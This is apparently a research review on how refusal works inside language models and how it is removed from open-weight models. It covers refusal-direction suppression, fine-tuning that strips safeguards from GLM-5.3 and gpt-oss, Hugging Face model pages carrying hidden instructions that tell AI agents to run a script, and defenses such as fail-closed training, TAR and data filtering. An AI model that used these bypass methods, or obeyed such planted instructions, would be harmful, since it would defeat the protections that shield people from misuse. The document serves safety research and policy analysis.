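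Suppressing a direction computed from just one kind of refusal usually worked badly on a pool of mixed requests. Suppressing the general safety direction reversed between 1.8% and 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that suppressing this direction made safety refusals collapse, and the mix of requests may not fully explain the difference. But suppressing a single direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 69.5% of refusals in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen.

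Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking the activations of Gemma and Llama down into smaller features. They found a small core of features that was active across the different kinds of refusal, and many others that were specific to one style or subject. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar arrangement when it compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. The two kinds shared a dominant direction, and each also had parts of its own.

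Other results are harder to reconcile with a single direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined the first four tokens of the answer in Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. All the activations together consistently predicted refusal better than the best single direction did, and steering along one direction failed. In Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters), no single component selectively removed refusal. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the model has already begun to answer when it produces these tokens.

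The clearest counterexample is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried three directions on it. One reversed 4% of refusals, another reversed none, and the third removed 88% only by making the output incoherent. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may give it several chances to refuse, but other differences in its training could also explain the result. An effective direction may still exist, since the paper tried only three.

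### How one direction can switch off many features

Most of these findings are compatible, because many features can take part in refusal even if suppressing one of them is enough to stop it. Similarly, a building may have smoke detectors in every room but only one siren, so cutting the wire to the siren silences the whole alarm.

In the notation of a fault tree, let a, b and c be the failures of three features that can each trigger a refusal through a shared signal, and let S be the failure of that signal. Refusal fails, F, if the signal fails or if all three features do:

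F = S + a · b · c

The features back each other up, but S is still a cut set with one member. Adding a fourth or fifth feature would not change that. Now suppose that refusals of violent requests can also travel by a separate route, whose failure is v. For those requests, the expression becomes

F = S · v + a · b · c · v

and suppressing the shared signal is no longer enough.

Real models seem to lie between these two cases. The mixed direction in Joad and colleagues' experiment behaves much like S, but between 13% and 31% of refusals remained, so some refusals probably happen by another route. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found also partly back one another up, since suppressing several had more effect than suppressing one. If losing any one direction were enough to stop refusal, having several would not make the model safer, because each would be a single point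 of failure.

Several of these experiments support narrower claims than their titles suggest:

| Claim | Evidence | Size of models, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing one direction stops most refusals | Arditi and colleagues; Joad and colleagues, for a direction from mixed refusals | 1.8–72 billion; 7–9 billion |
| The direction carries over between languages in which the model refuses reliably | Wang and colleagues; Ivanova | 7–14 billion |
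| Several separate directions influence refusal | Wollschläger and colleagues | Up to 14 billion |
| Safety training mainly changes the start of an answer | Qi and colleagues | 7 billion |
| None of the directions tried stops refusals cleanly | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* | 20 billion |

### Larger models and hosted ones

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The main exception is GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that suppressing one direction in this model cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven tests, though the model still refused some requests involving violence, sexual content and hate. Size alone therefore does not appear to protect a model, even if larger models have more directions that influence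 refusal.

There is almost no public evidence either way for the largest hosted models, because both causal tests require access to activations, which outsiders do not have. Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to proprietary models, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* leaves closed models to future work because its method requires access to their internals. The results on open models make a shared refusal signal plausible in hosted ones, since developers train both to refuse in broadly similar ways, but GPT-OSS-20B is a reason not to assume it.

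The developers of hosted models could run both tests themselves. The most informative figure they could publish would be the share of refusals that remain when they suppress the best direction they can find, broken down by topic and language. The average could be high even if no refusals remained on one topic.

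## What happens to safeguards when anyone can change the weights?

Safeguards that run on the developer's servers don't protect a downloaded model, and anyone who downloads it can remove most of the protection built into the weights. In 2026, removing most refusals from a leading open model costs a few thousand dollars and does little damage to its other abilities. How dangerous the modified model is depends mainly on what the original could do.

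### Two separate losses

The safeguards outside the weights disappear first, without anyone having to attack them. This loss was part of the worry about GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model made hacking skills cheaper and easier to get. A summary of that article on thenote.app adds that commercial services such as ChatGPT can detect and ban people who misuse them, while open models have fewer such checks.

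The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies of the model that people already have. If the model were hosted instead and turned out to answer some dangerous question, the developer could add a filter or retrain it for everyone.

The second loss is refusal itself, which comes with the download but which anyone holding the weights can train or edit away.

In August 2026, Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits.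 Once Z.ai published the weights, its access limits no longer restricted anyone with a copy, and the main safeguard left was the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

### Harmless training can weaken refusal

People who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore make it less safe.

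The likely reason is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found. Training on thousands of new examples in which the model answers helpfully from the first word would tend to weaken that effect, even if every example is harmless.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after being fine-tuned for a specialized field. It proposes copying the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights, which requires no further training. This could help a company that lost the safeguard by accident, but it doesn't stop someone from removing it deliberately.

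The damage is hard to measure because a model can stop refusing without becoming harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instruction data and scored them both for compliance with harmful requests and for the harmfulness of their answers. Compliance scores were generally higher than harmfulness scores because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. In the smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, compliance often rose during training while harmfulness fell, so the choice of measure could determine whether the model appeared to be getting more dangerous or safer. The paper suggests that small models' answers may be less coherent, which makes them harder to judge.

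### Deliberate removal on current models

The best-documented recent case is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, tested it in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

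Anthropic's researchers altered the model's weights to remove its refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, with no drop in performance on science questions. The computing cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

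As Vonk points out, Anthropic sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in this result. But outside work on the related GLM-5.3-Flash found similar results, as did OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained that model to stop refusing.

| Model | Tested by | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after | Effect on other behavior |
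|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Over 90% | 2–12% | No drop on science questions |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Shi and colleagues | 92–100% on six tests, 51% on a seventh | 8–48% | Wrong refusals of 250 harmless requests fell from six to none |
| gpt-oss-120b | Wallace and colleagues | Nearly all on one biology test | Near 0% | Kept its scores on general tests |

The 51% in the middle row is lower because many questions in that test are sensitive rather than harmful, and the original model answers them. Shi and colleagues could compare the two versions of GLM-5.3-Flash on 799 requests. The original refused 546 that the edited version did not, and the edited version complied with 537 of those. The edited version refused only two that the original did not. Refusals fell just as far on requests that were not used to prepare the edit, so its effect extended beyond the examples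 used to make it.

Newer models are not consistently harder to change. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors. "Abliteration" is slang for removing refusals by editing the refusal direction out of the weights. In development tests, two removal methods left an average of about 17 and 20 more refusals on the newer models than on the older ones, while two others left about 3 and 5 fewer. These results are only modestly reassuring, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Across 42 edited models, average ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points.

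In the same experiments, not every lost refusal led to a harmful answer. One automated classifier judged 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals harmful, and another judged 55.8% harmful. By the first classifier, 16.8% of all answers were neither refusals nor harmful. These figures imply that the edited models still refused about a third of the requests and gave harmful answers to between 38% and 51%, depending on the classifier. Those are averages over strong and weak removal methods, so the most effective edits probably led to harmful answers more often.

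Further training can also partly restore safeguards that someone has removed. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) started with models whose refusals had been edited away and trained them on ordinary examples, about one in a thousand of which was an explicit refusal. Much of the refusal behavior came back, although the training did not reverse the edit itself. A different kind of training, which scored the model's own answers, left the edit's effect in place. A company that builds on a modified model might therefore restore some of its safety unintentionally, just as others unintentionally lose it, but people who want an unrestricted model can keep the copy they have.

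### Removing refusal adds no knowledge

A refusal rate measures what a model is willing to do and says little about what it can do. Let *k* be the share of harmful tasks that a model could complete if it tried, and *w* the share that it is willing to try. If the model is no more willing to try easy tasks than hard ones, the share it completes is

k × w

Removing refusal raises *w* toward 1 and leaves *k* unchanged. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%. If a model of that ability refused nine in ten such requests, it would succeed about 1.2% of the time. Removing its refusals would raise that tenfold, to about 12%, but no higher.

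Removing a model's refusals does not give it new knowledge. If it never learned how to carry out a procedure, it will stop refusing but give a vague or wrong answer, perhaps a confident one. To give a better answer, it needs further training on the subject or a way to look the information up. Whether a developer can keep such knowledge out of a model in the first place is a separate question.

Two models with identical refusal rates before and after tampering can pose very different risks, because a weak model may be of little use to a criminal even after losing every safeguard.

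### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers who release open models have usually reported how often the released version refuses. Wallace and colleagues argue that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will change the released version. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore simulated such an attack by removing the model's refusals, then training versions to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking.

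The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI compared the results with its rules for dangerous abilities, which call for special protection when a model reaches the "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help toward creating known biological threats.

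In biology, the hostile training made a clear difference. On one test with long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline. Part of that gain was ability that the refusals had hidden, and part was new, much of it from better use of web search. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also compared it with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High. In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. In tests that the non-profit SecureBio helped to run, the two were about level.

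The hacking version hardly improved. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Scores on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks where a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The models failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing their time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early on promising ideas. Repeated attempts did not help much either. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional contest problems. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code but would attract attention on a live system.

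OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. OpenAI released the model.

This is a better test than counting refusals, and other developers could copy it, but it cannot establish a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training material and fairly simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. They also compared gpt-oss with rival open models that had not gone through the same hostile training. The comparison therefore understates what the rivals could do, and so probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

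A harder problem is that comparing a release only with models already available can hide a gradual rise in risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so the release added little. But every developer can make the same argument about a model slightly stronger than the last one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one appearing to be a large step, and they recommend looking at the absolute risk too.

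Open models have since become much better at hacking than gpt-oss. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability on a par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Anthropic then found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on a set of tasks that require taking full control of a program, while GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, according to Vonk. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded on 6%. In 2025, gpt-oss was reassuring because it wasn't very good at hacking. That reassurance doesn't extend to GLM-5.3, whose refusals are about as easy to remove as those of gpt-oss.

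### How many modified copies exist

Most people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests don't have to modify one themselves, because others have already done it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish and download models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

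Other counts are higher because they look beyond the tags:

| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | "Uncensored" models, among over 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with tags for removed safeguards, July 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) | Pages connected with removing safeguards | 12,360 |

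Each of these figures uses its own definition, so they do not show a trend. The 12,360 pages in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* include only 3,471 original modified models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies, which are usually easier to run on ordinary computers, and the rest are harmful training data and mixtures of models. There are on average more than two compressed copies for each original, so deleting an original may leave copies of it online. The same survey found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, recommend them or have one as the default.

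The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but each of the ten most popular had over 2.5 million, so a typical model must have had far fewer than the average. Download counts also don't show how people use the models. Some people want them for fiction or sexual content, and others may never run them.

A subscription service offering open models with their safeguards removed opened in September 2026, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). Its customers don't need the skill to change a model or the hardware to run one. But because the service is hosted, its operator could keep logs or ban customers, so some safeguards outside the model are possible again if the operator wants them or the law requires them.

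Downloading a modified model from a stranger is risky for the user too. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm Malspark found five malicious model pages on Hugging Face in November 2026, several of them advertising "uncensored" models. Two carried a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but one of the files was still available from another hosting service that day.

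### What the hosting platform forbids

Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reports. Because the ban depends on a model's purpose, it may not cover a model that never refuses, even though that model will write malicious code for anyone who asks.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another modified GLM-5.3 by the same creator stayed up, with a less explicit name and conditions that users must accept. The creator says this version refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. A version that a different developer describes as built for offensive cybersecurity also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

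The platform's main tool seems to have been a label, which may warn casual visitors but does not stop them from downloading a model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 16.5% of the uncensored models it identified were labeled as not for all audiences.

Uploaders can easily evade a rule based on a model's purpose by changing its description. A rule based on behavior, such as a limit on how many harmful requests a model may answer, would be harder to evade, but it would also affect models that people publish for research and require the platform to test thousands of uploads. A reasonable compromise might be to test only copies of the most capable models, since these could give users serious help with causing harm once their refusals are removed.

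### The dispute over legitimate use

People who remove safeguards say that doing so has no fixed purpose. The developer of one removal program told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine", and he regards refusals as censorship. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has published figures that would confirm this.

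Security work is the most persuasive example, because defenders often have to build an attack to learn whether a flaw is serious. A model that refuses to build attacks therefore refuses defenders as well as criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about the free distribution of these models but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues likewise say that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

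It is less clear how often safeguards block legitimate requests. The original GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly refused only six of the 250 harmless requests that Shi and colleagues tried (2.4%). But those requests only sounded dangerous, while real security work often requires the same code that a criminal would want. Refusals are probably much more common in that work, and much harder to call mistakes.

Safety researchers also need models without refusals, because refusals hide what a model can do. OpenAI needed one for its worst-case test of gpt-oss and used a version of o3 without refusals for comparison, but it did not publish the altered gpt-oss weights. Research of this kind can usually be done without giving everyone access to the models.

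Anthropic took the narrower approach with Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that it gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. The weakness is that Anthropic chooses whom to trust. A small company, an independent researcher or a foreign government may not get access, whereas any of them could use an open model without permission.

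Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards do not justify the risks, and stresses that creators lose control of these models once they release them. A determined criminal can remove safeguards without help, but Woodward points to the gap between what such a criminal can do and what anyone can get from a website. That seems right, though the gap is narrow for a group that can spend a few thousand dollars and much wider for a teenager with a laptop.

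Lawfare is more pessimistic, arguing that governments cannot keep dangerous models from bad actors and should put their effort into securing computer systems instead. Better security is worth having whoever is right about open models. But it takes time, and delaying the spread of a new ability by even a few months gives defenders a chance to fix some of the flaws that attackers could use it to find.

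By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But that is a short time, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no records with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model was used.

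Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 work on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn." According to Stokel-Walker, Arditi would like researchers to study how people could customize a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no limits. Companies that sell fine-tuning while keeping the weights private already offer something close to this.

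### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains a private copy that stays on its servers. OpenAI already offered this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* warned that existing protections could restrict a model while it answered users but did not cover the risks of letting customers train it.

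Such a customer can weaken the refusals but cannot switch off the filters. If fine-tuning has removed refusal completely, the hosted model's fault tree, H = R · I · O, loses the R for refusal and keeps only the two filters:

H = I · O

With the earlier illustrative figures and independent filters, the model gives a harmful answer to one harmful request in ten thousand.

The margin shrinks if both filters run on the same guard model. With G again for a failure of that model, and i and o for the filters' private faults, the expression becomes

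H = G + i · o

and the guard model is now a single point of failure. It was not one before the customer's training, because refusal stood behind it. If all the misses come from the guard model, one harmful request in a hundred gets through.

Unlike a developer that publishes weights, the company can also inspect the customer's examples, test the finished copy before anyone uses it, and delete the copy if something goes wrong. Inspecting the examples is not enough, because harmless data can also weaken refusal and would pass a screen for harmful material. Testing the finished copy catches both accidental and deliberate loss of refusal if the tests cover the topics on which refusals have weakened. No test covers every topic, so a company that sells fine-tuning should choose its filters assuming that some of its customers' models never refuse.

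## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they are hard to remove?

Present evidence suggests that developers can only partly make safeguards in the weights hard to remove. They can train a model so that no single internal feature controls refusal, but no published test seems to show that this kind of refusal survives fine-tuning. Methods designed to survive fine-tuning have mostly failed when other researchers tested them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better for biology in a small model, but it did much less to limit the hacking skills of a very large one.

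### Teaching a model to refuse in several ways

Many features contribute to refusal in current models, but suppressing one direction is often enough to stop it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls this kind of refusal fail-open, because the model answers when part of the mechanism fails. This is a slightly loose use of the engineering term, since nothing has crashed or timed out.

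They tested four models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests. Suppressing the refusal direction raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Each of six kinds of prompt-only attack also usually weakened the direction, by up to 83%. Attacks that look quite different therefore seem to exploit the same weakness, which remains if a developer blocks them one at a time.

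Coalson and Hong's remedy is to make the model learn other ways of refusing. The training goes through these steps:

1. Find a direction whose suppression stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to a list, and suppress every direction on the list while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Retrain the model to refuse those requests anyway, without changing how it responds to harmless ones.
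4. Return to the first step with the retrained model.

The training ran for ten rounds. Each round suppressed the whole list of directions, because otherwise the model could have fallen back on one from an earlier round. The suppression happened only during training, so the finished model can use every direction it has learned. In Llama 3 8B, suppressing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers to only 1%. In a version trained with only the newest direction suppressed in each round, the rate rose to 97% in the same test.

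The retraining step minimizes a sum of two penalties:

L = L_safe + λ · L_util

L_safe applies to harmful requests. For a request x and a refusal made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L_safe = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens, listed directions suppressed)

This penalty is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability. A two-token refusal with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 has a penalty of 0.92, and raising the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95 cuts the penalty to 0.16.

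L_util applies to harmless requests, with no suppression:

L_util = Σ KL(p_original ‖ p_new)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The penalty therefore grows as the retrained model's predictions move away from the original's. Without the penalty, a model could learn to refuse everything. λ sets how much the penalty counts. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests that Gemma 2 2B answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, but it also raised average attack success from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose a λ of 1.

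They trained five models this way and attacked each with the same six kinds of prompt attack:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless requests answered before | Harmless requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 99% | 86% |
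| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 96% | 97% |

After training, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, down from about 95%. Each harmless-request figure is a simple average of two rates, one for ordinary requests and one for a set of 50 that only sound dangerous. Most of the drop was in the second set, where Llama 2 answered 72% before training and 46% after.

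Four rival defenses had average attack success rates between 2.1% and 11.1%. Coalson and Hong's method differed from the best rival by only 0.44 percentage points, which could be chance. The stronger argument for their method is that its models stayed more useful. The rivals' models answered at most 77.8% of harmless requests on average.

### Where redundant refusal still breaks

The training worked less well in some cases than the averages suggest. One of the six attacks still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B. Coalson and Hong also tried starting the model's answer with the opening words of a harmful reply. Their training cut harmful answers in this test from 49.6% to 21.7% on average, but Llama 3 8B still gave them at least 83.5% of the time. Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer may explain this. If all of a model's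 routes to refusal act at the start of an answer, an attacker who supplies the start bypasses them all at once.

Someone with the weights can also search the finished model for a new direction to suppress. When Coalson and Hong did so, harmful answers reached 17% in Llama 3 8B and at most 1.5% in three other models. That is a large improvement on the original models, but Coalson and Hong did not test models that reason before answering, as most leading models now do. They warn that such models may refuse through different mechanisms, so their method might not apply directly.

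The biggest gap is fine-tuning, which Coalson and Hong did not test as an attack. Every attack they report either works through the text or suppresses parts of the model while it runs. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the failures of the separate routes to refusal, and let W be a round of hostile fine-tuning that disables them all. Refusal then fails, F, if

F = S₁ · S₂ · … · Sₙ + W

The training removes a single point of failure inside the model for users of a hosted chatbot, who usually cannot change its weights. For someone with a copy of the weights, changing them is still enough on its own to defeat the safeguards. Coalson and Hong built the extra routes by fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 examples per round, and fine-tuning of a similar size may well remove them.

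### Rehearsing the attack during training

The best-known attempt to prevent W is TAR, a method introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), the developer's training program repeatedly runs a short practice attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that such an attack would achieve less.

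If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after an attack, ordinary safety training tries to reduce

harm(θ)

whereas TAR tries to reduce

harm(A(θ))

A related method, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning backfire instead of resisting it. Both methods depend on the developer guessing what attackers will do, and attackers can try something the developer didn't expect.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples, and described TAR as the first method to hold up under the paper's tests. Within months, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided not to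 use TAR even as a comparison, because it was expensive and delicate to train and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

It is easy to overstate how durable a safeguard is, because an attack may fail due to poor training settings rather than the safeguard itself. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a review which found that papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defense, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

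Hossain and colleagues therefore searched over many variations of each attack and kept the most harmful result. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a model that has stopped refusing but lost its general abilities is of little use. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

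Researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, five of which had special defenses. Every model's worst score was above 0.74, where higher scores are worse. The most effective defense, TAR, lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 18% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept that much loss in accuracy for such a small gain in protection.

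One of the other defended models had been trained to keep refusing when a refusal direction is suppressed, which is a simpler version of the idea behind Coalson and Hong's method. Hossain and colleagues found no clear improvement in its resistance to tampering. A model with many independent routes to refusal might do better, but this result gives little reason to expect it.

They then applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* also found such defenses vulnerable in tests of TAR and SEAM.

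The defenses did better against a deliberately weakened attack that used less training and far less harmful material. After tuning, a defense called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such defenses could help a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, because it can limit how long customers train and screen out most harmful examples. Against the strong attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher with every defense.

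Even a safeguard that made fine-tuning prohibitively difficult would not be enough, because it could leave other attacks open. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since they can manipulate its prompts or activations much more easily.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place, whereas the methods so far all try to stop a model from using what it knows. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. The researchers removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text.

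Closely checking hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing, so the filter works in stages. A program first searches for terms on a blocklist and passes any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then checks whether the rest are really about dangerous biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches, which removes more harmless science.

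O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Models can guess many of the answers from the wording of the options, and always picking the longest option scores 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not appear to decline.

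The filtered models then went through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. They resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics.

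Refusal training lowers w, the willingness term in the earlier expression k × w, but a short round of fine-tuning can raise it again. Filtering lowers k, the ability term. To raise k, an attacker has to find good material on the subject and train the model on it, which takes far more training than getting the model to use knowledge it already has.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning still costs fairly little. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, which many individuals could afford. The same training would cost much more for a leading model, but so would anything else an attacker did with it. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so their results don't show how much more training would fully restore the knowledge.

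The models were also small, and their makers did not train them to compete with the best models of their size. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in the training text. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect by adding false information about biological threats to the training text, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models learned enough about the subject's style from the false documents to guess better.

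### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used a form of filtering on a far larger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's account. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the later training text and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

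The test asked each model to build a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts per task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

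The new training raised K3's score by 57.2 percentage points, and the filtering lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. Someone who downloads the released model and removes its refusals gets a tool that can solve four in five of these tasks.

The filtering did put the model below DeepSeek's, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. As Maier points out, this aim is relative to other models, so meeting it does not require low ability. Wallace and colleagues' warning about a gradual rise in risk applies here too.

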